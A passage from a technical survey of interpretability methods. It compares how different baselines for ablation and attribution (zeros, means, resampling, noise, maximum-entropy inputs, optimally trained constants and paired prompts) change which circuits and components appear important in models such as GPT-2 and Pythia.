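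They use "resampling" to mean paired-prompt patching. To make the altered prompt, they replace the repeated words with random words from the same frequency band and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Circuits from different bands contained somewhat different connections. To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have raised accuracy much more in their own condition than in the others. Under resampling, they raised it slightly more in their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, a statistically significant difference in every model. The table compares this advantage across baselines, in percentage points calculated from rounded averages.

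| Model | Advantage, resampling | Advantage, zeros | Advantage, means | Accuracy gained in own condition, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −11.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage depends on the resampled activations and does not reflect real specialisation. Their main evidence is that the advantage almost disappears when activations are replaced with zeros. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models' accuracy to below 0.4%, as the team acknowledges, so the added connections had almost no effect in any condition and the conditions could barely differ. Only Pythia-160M provides a useful comparison, and it gained 12.7 points both in its own condition and in the others.

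Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was bigger than under resampling, so the lack of significance there may reflect noisier measurements. In these three models, the connections common to all conditions had an accuracy of at most 0.5% under mean ablation, so the gains started from near zero.

An artefact could have arisen from differences in replacement values between bands. A circuit extracted on rare words was selected to work alongside activations from other rare words, and testing it on common words changes those activations too. Mean ablation would have the same problem if the means were also computed separately for each band, but zero ablation would not, because zeros are the same in every band. The experiment does not isolate this explanation, but drawing replacements from a mixture of bands would test it.

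On the team's second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage under resampling, of 1.9 points. This fell to 0.2 points with zeros and roughly zero with means. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested these differences between baselines directly, neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They point out that a result can be significant under one intervention and not another even if the two results don't really differ, and conclude that this task "does not establish the same artifact". The same caution should apply to the copying task.

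These effects can be larger when a circuit leaves most of the network ablated. Senthil Kumar also tested some of the small circuits found with paired prompts by replacing the ablated values with means instead. On a task about Python documentation, a circuit of up to 512 connections in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but one with the same limit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, as did one of up to 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B. Circuits that kept most of the network's connections were the ones that generally withstood a change of baseline, because few values were replaced.

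## Uninformative inputs: noise, maximum entropy and neutral outputs

A resampled activation can give later layers a wrong name where the researcher wanted no name at all. An obvious remedy is a baseline that carries no information, but researchers have understood "no information" in three ways:

- An input without content, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens (filler that brings texts to the same length).
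- A draw from the distribution with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a distribution is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and it is greatest when they are all equally likely. For images, this gives random noise.
- An input on which the network is undecided, so that its output favours no answer.

These can be three different inputs. Suppose a network judges whether a photograph shows day or night from its average brightness b, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

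probability of night = 1 / (1 + e^(20(b − 0.3)))

The network assigns a 99.8% probability of night to a black image, which has a brightness of 0. Darkness is evidence for night, so no image gets a higher probability of night than this one, even though it has no content. Random noise has an average brightness of about 0.5, and the network assigns it a 98.2% probability of day. The network assigns equal probabilities to day and night only at an average brightness of 0.3, which could be a plain dark grey image or a detailed photograph of a harbour at dusk.

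### The starting point of an attribution

Most work on uninformative baselines concerns inputs rather than internal activations. It comes from feature attribution, which divides a network's output among the features of its input, such as pixels or words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced a popular method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare it with its absence, which the method represents by a baseline input x′.

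The gradient at the actual input can miss a feature's contribution. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. Integrated gradients instead follows the straight line from the baseline to the input:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

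The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), whatever the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision and a vector of zeros for each word in text. They describe a natural baseline as one where the prediction is neutral, and they advise checking that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. With a thousand classes, these criteria agree, because a neutral prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1%. With two classes they conflict, because a neutral prediction gives "day" 50%, while a score near zero for "day" means a probability near 100% for "night".

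The day-or-night network shows how much the starting point matters. A photograph with 90% black pixels and 10% white pixels from street lamps has a brightness of 0.1, and the network gives "night" a probability of 98.2%.

| Baseline image | Probability of night on the baseline | Credit to black pixels | Credit to white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.8% | 0 | −0.02 |
| Random noise, averaged over many draws | 1.8% | 1.08 | −0.12 |
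| Grey at which the network is undecided | 50% | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The black pixels are the reason for the prediction, but they receive no attribution under the black baseline because they do not differ from it.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed the same problem using Inception V4, a classifier of everyday photographs. Whatever colour they used as the baseline, the method ignored pixels of that colour, even in the main object. They also described a hypothetical medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is zero, a baseline of zero gives blood sugar no importance, even though that level would be fatal.

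Each alternative they tried had a drawback. The image furthest in colour from the original contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy shifts credit towards fine detail, since blurring barely changes smooth areas. Random noise can match a pixel by chance. Averaging over many draws solves that problem but requires choosing a distribution instead of a single image. They also considered drawing baselines from the training images.

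To compare these options, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 images and measured how quickly support for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. Blurring did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so baselines may score well partly because they resemble the replacement pixels. The researchers reached no conclusion about which baseline was best.

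Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that such tests can favour particular methods even for a linear model. The best methods rank pixels by weight times value if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but by weight alone if it adds uniform noise. They also gave the classifier ResNet50V2 eight images made entirely of common baselines, and it confidently assigned classes to most of them.

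Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, likewise object that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency. They instead compute a baseline by changing the input in a direction that makes the model unlearn that input.

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black image as a baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, comparing it to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. They acknowledge that an object detector given a black image still outputs boxes and class scores, and they treat those outputs as the baseline for its other outputs. This approach is consistent and makes black a workable default. The analogy supports no more than that, because the road is a convenient reference point and a car's speed can also be measured relative to another car.

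### Letting the output define neutrality

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that zeros and black images are uninformative to people but not necessarily to the model, as with a classifier that tells black images from white ones. Tan's baseline is the input that makes the network's output as close to uniform as possible:

x′ = the x that maximises H(softmax(logits on x))

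The maximum entropy baseline is an input that makes the model's output as uncertain as possible. Despite the name, it is not random noise, because it maximises the entropy of the output rather than of a distribution over inputs.

Tan first tested it on small artificial datasets with known relevant features. The attributions were most accurate when the baseline was close to the value at which output entropy peaked. For handwritten digits, whose true attributions are unknown, Tan compared the results with a combination of other attribution methods. In two networks whose entropy peaked far from zero, the best baseline also moved away from zero, though not exactly to the peak. Tan gave every feature in a baseline the same value, so the digit tests covered only images of a single shade of grey.

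A neutral output can also result from balanced evidence. A cat-or-dog classifier may assign equal probability to the two classes both for a blank wall and for a picture of both animals. If the picture of both animals is the baseline for a photograph of a cat, some of the credit for "cat" will go to the pixels where the baseline shows the dog.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) address the same problem for Shapley values, another attribution method. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the features could be switched. Izzo and colleagues define a neutral output as the threshold at which a decision-maker's choice would change. A bank that refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 10% therefore needs a different neutral baseline from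 a bank whose limit is 20%, even if both use the same network.

Many different applicants can be at the threshold, such as one with a high income and large debts and another with a low income and small debts. To narrow the choice, Izzo and colleagues require every feature to be equally extreme. They set features that raise the output to their pth percentile and features that lower it to their (100 − p)th. In a network with one layer, p = 0 gives the lowest possible output and p = 100 the highest, so if the output changes continuously in between, some p must give the threshold. Deeper networks need a search through every layer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

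They tested this baseline on artificial data and on credit card defaults. Only the neutral baseline made the network's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data as they replaced features. This result is partly automatic, because they chose a baseline at which the network outputs a probability of 0.5, where their measure of confidence is zero. In another test, they retrained the network without the features that each method ranked highest. Drawing baselines from the data did best on the artificial datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data.

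Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, take up Tan's idea without fixing a baseline input in advance. They start from the actual image and change it step by step so that the network's prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. The final image therefore depends on the starting one. They add that the target could instead favour a chosen alternative class or be a tie between two classes. Such targets are used to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another, while uniform probabilities are for someone with no particular alternative in mind.

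Picard and colleagues look for neutrality in the input to the network's last layer. They optimise an image so that this input is all zeros, which leaves the layer's constants to determine the prediction. These images removed more information than the usual baselines for the same departure from familiar images. But the constants may favour some classes, and moving a constant from the last layer into the one before it would change which image produces the zeros. The method therefore has the same difficulty as zero ablation.

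### A token that training made neutral

Some networks learn a neutral input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concerns a diffusion language model, which learns to write by filling in tokens that a special mask token has replaced. The paper uses the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients because the model has learned to treat it as an absence of information at that position. The mask token provides the neutral third value that the component with outputs 4 and 6 lacked, and its neutrality comes from training rather than from a researcher's assumption about what counts as empty.

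A mask still indicates that some token belongs at its position. A text of only masks would presumably also lead the model to favour common words, so masking does not necessarily make the output neutral.

Models such as GPT-2, which learn only to predict the next token, have no mask token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tried integrated gradients on a language model with zeros as the baseline. The method gave far too much credit to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average token vector as possible baselines for RoBERTa. It holds that the chosen baseline should produce an output close to zero, so the mask token is not automatically the baseline even for a model trained with masks.

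### Adding noise to a prompt

Noise is also common in experiments on internal activations. Meng and colleagues introduced the usual version in 2022, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping in a matched token. Both versions use three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
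2. Corrupt the tokens that determine the answer, either by adding noise to their vectors or by replacing them with similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum", and run the model again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run with one component's saved activation restored, and measure how far the original answer recovers.

The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the token vectors. In principle, this is not enough to erase the token. Suppose the 768 numbers in each of GPT-2 small's token vectors were independent, with standard deviation σ. Two tokens would then be about 39σ apart. A decoder that knew both vectors would mistake one for the other only if the noise moved the first more than halfway towards the second, about 19.6σ. The noise has a standard deviation of only 3σ in any one direction, so this would happen less than once in a billion tries. Real names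 resemble each other more than random vectors do, which makes mistakes likelier. Still, noise of this size works mainly because the model cannot decode the corrupted vector, not because the information is gone.

Zhang and Nanda first looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. They restored five neighbouring layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found earlier, but the peak was barely visible with matched tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, matched tokens gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

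They also searched for important attention heads in three tasks. The first was IOI. In the second, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In the third, a four-layer model had to supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. They counted a head as located if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table counts only the heads that helped the model, and for the documentation task it includes only effects at the last token.

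| Task | Score | Located with matched tokens | Located with noise | Located with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| IOI | Probability | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Later year | Logit difference | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Later year | Probability | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Documentation | Logit difference | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Documentation | Probability | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two methods agreed fairly well on IOI when Zhang and Nanda scored it by logit difference, but poorly on the later-year task under either score. When they used noise and scored by probability, one early head in IOI even seemed to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

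Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from the heads that copy the answer in IOI. On ordinary prompts, these heads give the right name 58% of their attention. After a swap of the repeated name, they attend in the same way to the other name, which is now the right answer. After noise, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

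By one standard, that split makes noise more neutral than a swap, since a model without information about which name was repeated should favor neither. But the noise apparently also disrupted other information that the copying heads use. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally signal which name the copying heads should avoid. This recovered the whole logit difference (104%) after a swap but only 49% after noise. If the noise had merely hidden which name was repeated, restoring these heads should have recovered most of the difference after noise too.

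Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They recommend matched tokens where possible and noise when no suitable token exists. Their results also depended on which tokens they corrupted. When they corrupted the first two names instead of the repetition, they located all three main copying heads with nearly every combination of method and score. The earlier experiments had missed most of these heads.

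### Greatest entropy, given what?

Normally distributed noise has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the same mean and variance, so it is maximally uninformative in one sense. Chan and colleagues proved that the resampling in causal scrubbing, their method of testing explanations by swapping activations, is maximally uninformative in a different sense.

Take the hypothesis that a single component is irrelevant. The test uses two inputs, X for the rest of the network and X′ for the component. Each must follow the reference distribution D. Their joint entropy is

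H(X, X′) = H(X) + H(X′) − I(X; X′)

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one input reveals about the other. D fixes the first two terms, and I is never negative, so the joint entropy is greatest when I is zero. That means drawing X′ independently of X, as resample ablation does.

A fuller hypothesis adds constraints. At each step of the explanation, the values that feed into that step must occur together as often as they do on ordinary inputs. The theorem states that, of all the ways to choose inputs that satisfy these constraints, causal scrubbing has the greatest entropy. The proof works backwards through the explanation, which it lays out as a tree with the output at the root:

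1. Draw a line across the connections that feed the output. The constraints fix the distribution of their values, so there is nothing to maximise yet.
2. Move the line back past one step of the explanation. Let y be that step's result, x the values that feed it, and z everything else the line crosses. Because x determines y, H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y).
3. The constraints fix H(x) and H(y), and H(y, z) is already as large as possible from the previous stage. Causal scrubbing chooses x by looking only at y, so x reveals nothing more about z, and the last term is zero. H(x, z) is therefore as large as it can be.
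4. Repeat until the line reaches the inputs.

If the set of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution achieves this maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

The theorem is a good reason to draw replacements independently once the constraints are chosen, but it doesn't justify choosing those constraints, including D. The component that outputs 4 or 6 shows how much the choice matters. Each row below gives the maximum-entropy replacement under different constraints and the average squared change in each readout.

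| What is fixed | Replacement with the greatest entropy | Effect on a − 5 | Effect on (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is 4 or 6 | 4 or 6, equally likely | 2 | 0 |
| The value lies between 4 and 6 | Uniform between 4 and 6 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| The value is a whole number from 0 to 10 | All eleven numbers equally likely | 11 | 159 |
| The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 1 | Normal distribution | 2 | 2 |

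For continuous values, the answer also depends on how the network encodes them. For example, cubing the component's output moves the midpoint of a uniform draw from 5 to the equivalent of 5.19, just as it moved the mean. Resampling from D avoids this problem because D supplies the probabilities as well as the possible values.

The same choice arises with prompts. If a researcher fixes the IOI templates and allows any three different names, entropy is greatest when every combination of names is equally likely, much as in the ABC prompts. If the researcher fixes only the vocabulary and the length, entropy is greatest for strings of random tokens, which have no grammar and usually no names. The researcher cannot use entropy to choose between these sets of constraints, because each distribution has the greatest entropy that its constraints allow.

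## The constant that damages the network least

Selecting a baseline by entropy requires choosing constraints first. Li and Janson instead select the constant that changes the network's outputs least. They call this method, optimal ablation, "in a certain sense, a canonical choice" for measuring a component's importance.

They begin their argument by asking what best performance the network could have achieved on a task without the component. They define each part of this question precisely.

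| Part of the question | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "performance on a task" | The average loss over the task's prompts, measured against the full network's own predictions |
| "the network could have achieved" | Only the component's value changes, and everything else in the network stays fixed |
| "without the component" | The replacement value carries no information about the input |
| "best" | The smallest loss gap that meets the other conditions |

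The condition for "without" is what makes an ablation total. Li and Janson call other ablations, such as paired-prompt patching, partial.

Li and Janson need to justify asking about the best performance, because a researcher could equally ask about typical performance. They argue that all total ablations of a component remove the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the value it inserted.

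### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson contrast spoofing, the damage from inserted information, with deletion, the damage from lost information. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that receives one of two inputs, x or x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The classifier assigns the first label to x and the second to x′, both with certainty.

If the component's information were deleted, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its normal prediction would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher spoofs the component by inserting its value for x′ while the input is x, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite. Resampling spoofs the component on half of all draws, so its average loss is also infinite, although the component carried only one bit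 of information.

Spoofing can also create a contradiction inside the network. In the readout (a − w)², for example, w is a copy of a, and resampling a makes the two disagree. The best constant, 5, reduces the effect from 8 to 1 but not to 0, because 5 differs from both 4 and 6. Li and Janson accept that their method can leave some spoofing behind, particularly when a component normally conveys strong, exact information and no value is a compromise between the possibilities.

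### Why no total ablation does less damage

Write G(a) for the loss gap when the component always has the value a:

G(a) = E[L(M(X; do(A = a)), M(X))], with X drawn from D

The optimal constant a* is the value that minimises G. The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short:

1. Take any total ablation. Its replacement value ã may be random, but it is independent of the input X.
2. Group the runs by replacement value. Because of the independence, the runs with ã = a contain the same mixture of inputs as the whole task, so their average loss is G(a).
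3. The loss gap of the whole ablation is therefore E[G(ã)], an average of G over the replacement values.
4. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, so E[G(ã)] ≥ G(a*).

The component that outputs 4 or 6 feeds the readout a − 5, where a is the component's output. Under squared error, fixing the output at 4 or 6 gives a gap of G(4) = G(6) = 2, and fixing it at 5 gives G(5) = 1. Resampling averages G(4) and G(6), so its gap is 2. No mixture of constants can have a gap below 1, because a mixture's gap is an average of its constants' gaps and the smallest of those is G(5).

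The second step fails for partial ablations, since a replacement that depends on the input can do less damage than any constant. In the extreme case, replacing each activation with itself has no effect.

In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which uses a similar constant to prune networks, derives a formula by approximating the loss around each activation with a quadratic curve. If s is the slope of the loss on a given input and h is its curvature, the best constant is

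c* = (sum of h × A) / (sum of h) − (sum of s) / (sum of h)

provided that the curvatures add up to a positive number. With Li and Janson's loss, the slopes are zero, because the loss is at its minimum when the component has its own value. What remains is a mean that gives more weight to inputs on which the output is more sensitive. If 4 and 6 are equally common but the curvature is three times as great at 4, the constant is 4.5 rather than 5.

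### Results for single components

Li and Janson compared six replacement rules on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The table combines their results.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
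| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The proof shows that the optimal gap is no larger than the gaps for the other total ablations, but it doesn't show that the differences will be this large. Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing.

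They also cite the correlations as support, because they consider paired prompts the best earlier way to isolate deletion, and optimal ablation's ranking of components is the closest to the paired-prompt ranking. This agreement won't reassure someone who doubts that paired prompts isolate deletion. The two methods also agree much less on the sizes of effects than on their order. The two gaps are similar for the median component, but the average optimal gap is only about 12% of the average paired-prompt gap, so the methods must differ greatly on a few components with large effects. These may be heads that write names, since a paired prompt makes such a head supply a wrong name, while a constant can leave the choice to other heads.

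Li and Janson also applied the idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They repeated Meng and colleagues' restoration experiment, but replaced the subject's token vectors with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. The constant reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, whereas noise reduced it to 12.3%. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%.

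The constant gave sharper results, with almost no recovery from layers in the middle of the network. However, Li and Janson trained it to make restoring the component under test as successful as possible. They evaluated it on separate prompts, so the recovery was not merely a result of overfitting to the training prompts, but a high recovery is still high only for the corruption most favourable to that component.

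### Results for circuits

To find circuits, Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections between components and searched for a small set that reproduces the model's behaviour. Their search algorithm gives each connection a probability of being kept. On each run, it keeps some connections, cuts others, and blends the real value with the replacement for the rest. The blending shows whether keeping a connection would reduce the loss. The algorithm trains the replacement constants at the same time.

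For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. As Li and Janson point out, paired prompts remove less information than optimal constants, so the higher loss with paired prompts is evidence of spoofing. The comparison with paired prompts is more informative than the one with resampling, because the proof already guarantees that optimal constants do no worse than resampling on any given circuit.

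Li and Janson also compared these circuits with ones that researchers had found by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade IOI circuit's. With every other rule, the search found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson trust the handmade circuit because it came from a detailed study of the mechanism, so they count the smaller difference as evidence for their baseline. But the difference would also be smaller if optimal constants can partly repair a poor circuit.

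Later comparisons of circuit methods cannot settle which baseline is right. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced in 2025, scores a method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes. That curve assumes some rule for replacing what lies outside the circuit, so a method's rank shows how well it chooses connections under that rule. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two techniques were particularly effective in a competition based on MIB: combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. Both improve the choice of connections and could work with any baseline.

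### What the optimum depends on

The best constant depends on the loss. Suppose a component outputs 4 on 60% of inputs and 6 on the rest, and the next layer subtracts 5 from that output. The mean, 4.8, is the constant that minimises squared error, but the median, 4, minimises absolute error.

A component's measured importance also depends on whether the loss compares the ablated network with the full network or with the correct answers. Li and Janson describe a network that computes a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise has no importance when the loss uses the correct answers, but it has some when the loss uses the full network's predictions.

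The choice of task matters too, as it does for means and resampling. For the feature that detects Python code, the loss gap is zero if every prompt is Python. On general text, no single constant suits both Python and other input, so the gap is positive if later layers use the feature to distinguish them.

Even with the loss and task fixed, more than one constant can give the smallest gap. For the readout (a − 5)², 4 and 6 are equally good constants, even if one marks every subject as singular and the other as plural. The choice doesn't affect this readout but could greatly affect another, so the proof establishes a unique effect size but not a unique resting state.

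### Constants that favour the common answer

A constant carries no information about which prompt the network is reading, but it can carry information about the task. For example, a single component might determine whether the network answers "yes" or "no". If both answers are equally common, the best constant makes the network give each a probability of 50%, for a loss gap of 0.69. If "yes" is the correct answer for 99% of the prompts, the best constant makes the network give "yes" a probability of 99%, which reduces the gap to 0.06.

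The component works identically in both cases. The smaller figure correctly measures how much the component's information contributes on those prompts, because someone who knew only the task could usually guess the answer. It would be misleading as a measure of whether the component determines the answer on a given prompt. Balancing the answers in the dataset avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to decide which answers to balance.

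The method also does not account for a component's usual level. Because an optimal constant provably does no more damage than the mean, the method must assign almost no importance to any component that barely matters under mean ablation. This includes the massive activations that LLaMA2-7B needs to function.

Other parts of the network can also reduce the loss gap by responding to the ablation. In their study of true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the neurons that mainly carried the verdict. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the signal from those neurons, and 52 of the 68 were what they call counterweights, whose opposition to the verdict shrinks as the signal weakens. Removing the signal therefore also removes some of the opposition to it, so the network loses less than the signal normally contributes.

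Every baseline has this problem, but their results also show why there may be no constant that is neutral for every pair of statements. If the neutral midpoint differs between pairs, a constant that is neutral for one pair will favour "true" or "false" on another.

Chan and colleagues' example of a network with a spare module shows a deeper problem. If M3 takes over perfectly whenever M2 outputs 0, the optimal constant for M2 is 0 and the loss gap is zero. This correctly shows that the network can perform equally well without M2, but it doesn't show that M2 produced the answers on every ordinary run. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because redundant mechanisms waste capacity, but GPT-2 small has backup heads on IOI, the task they studied most closely.

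### Many constants at once

The danger grows when a circuit experiment chooses many constants together. Suppose components s and t both output 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and a third component, g, outputs 0 on every prompt in the task. The next layer computes

t + g × s

The full network gets its answer from t, because g blocks s. Suppose a circuit contains only s, and t and g are replaced with constants. Their means are both 0 if the answers are balanced, so mean ablation makes the output 0 and the circuit fails. Optimal ablation sets t to 0 and g to 1, which makes the output s and reproduces every answer. The circuit then has a loss gap of zero, even though the full network never used s on this task.

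There is theoretical reason to think that adjusting constants alone can greatly change what a network computes. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide network with fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs if training adjusts only the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. The learned biases switch off the neurons that the function does not need. In an experiment, a network with 32,000 hidden neurons learned seven image-classification tasks using the same random weights and a different set of biases for each task. It mostly did about as well as a fully trained network.

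Optimal constants act like biases on the components that receive them. Ablating every head and MLP in GPT-2 small would involve 144 × 64 + 12 × 768 = 18,432 adjustable numbers, more than half as many as the 32,000 biases in that experiment. The comparison is loose, because a constant in the residual stream affects thousands of neurons together and can't adjust each one separately. Li and Janson also use only one constant per component, the same at every token position after the first. They decided against a separate constant for every connection partly because this might let the network compute more.

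To check whether their constants create mechanisms, they compared the circuits their search found with random circuits of similar size. The table gives the losses for circuits with 400 to 500 connections on IOI and 200 to 300 on the task of completing a later year.

| Task | Replacement | Random circuits | Circuit from the search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 17 |
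| IOI | Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 4 |
| IOI | Optimal constant | 2.723 | 0.176 | 15 |
| IOI | Paired prompt | 4.264 | 0.191 | 22 |
| Later year | Mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 31 |
| Later year | Resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 38 |
| Later year | Optimal constant | 0.900 | 0.029 | 31 |
| Later year | Paired prompt | 1.785 | 0.021 | 85 |

Random circuits remained far worse than selected ones, so the constants could not make arbitrary parts of GPT-2 small perform the task. Li and Janson stress that the difference, divided by the spread among random circuits, was largest under optimal ablation, but this is because the spread was small. Measured by the ratio of the losses, optimal constants separated random from selected circuits about as well as means did, and less well than paired prompts. On IOI, optimal constants also made random circuits look considerably better than any other rule did. Li and Janson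 stopped training the constants after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller trial suggested that more training would have helped the random circuits little.

This rules out the crudest version of the worry, but not the case of t, g and s. A random circuit rarely contains a complete unused mechanism, but a search that trains the constants alongside the circuit could find one. A harder test would use a nonsense task that the network never learned, like the one Drori gave to circuits pruned with zeros.

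A low loss also doesn't show that a replacement is sound. Oskin judged zero to be the least informative replacement for testing circuits, even though it preserved the most predictions. Li and Janson's loss gives some protection because it penalises a circuit that is more confident than the full network, but it can't detect a circuit that gives the right probabilities for the wrong reasons.

### How far the proof reaches

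The proof gives optimal ablation the modest kind of privilege, since the smallest loss gap is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question for a stated loss and task. It gives no reason to prefer that question to asking which mechanism the network normally uses or what happens when an engineer deletes a component. The same averaging argument shows that no total ablation does more damage than the most damaging constant, if one exists, so the case for the least damaging constant depends on the reasons for asking about "best" performance. Li and Janson themselves say there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is canonical.

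The optimal constant needs training, unlike the older baselines, so whether it should be the default is partly a practical question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists the optimal constant among the alternatives to zero but does not use it.

The method is most conclusive when the gap is small on new prompts from the task. Finding such a constant proves that the network can nearly reproduce its behaviour on those prompts without the component's information about the input. A large gap is less conclusive, because gradient descent may have missed a better constant, or every constant may give the rest of the network misleading information.

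## Paired prompts and the alternatives a user has in mind

Optimal ablation ranks components much as paired prompts do, but it measures how well the model can do without a component's information. Someone who asks why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" usually wants to know why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of the social sciences by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event relative to another that did not occur, answering questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?"

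If a user can write the alternative they have in mind as a second prompt, x′, then running the network on x′ gives a baseline value, A(x′), for every component. Replacing a component's original value, A(x), with A(x′) is called paired-prompt patching, or an interchange intervention.

The choice of x′ determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from an Italian translation locates components that process the prompt's language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country locates components that determine which fact the model retrieves. Zero ablation could disturb all of these components together.

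### One prompt, three kinds of alteration

Wang and colleagues used altered prompts to study four attention heads in GPT-2 small that they call S-inhibition heads. S stands for the subject, the name that occurs twice. These heads act at the last token and steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", they could mark either the name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the first name"). Both signals lead to "Mary", so this prompt alone can't distinguish them.

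Wang and colleagues therefore copied the four heads' outputs from altered prompts into runs on the original ones. The table illustrates each alteration with the flowers prompt and gives the average logit difference after the copying. Positive values favour the original prompt's correct answer, here "Mary".

| Names in the altered prompt | Its right answer | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
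|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (unaltered) | Mary | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Gary and Nora … Gary | Nora | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
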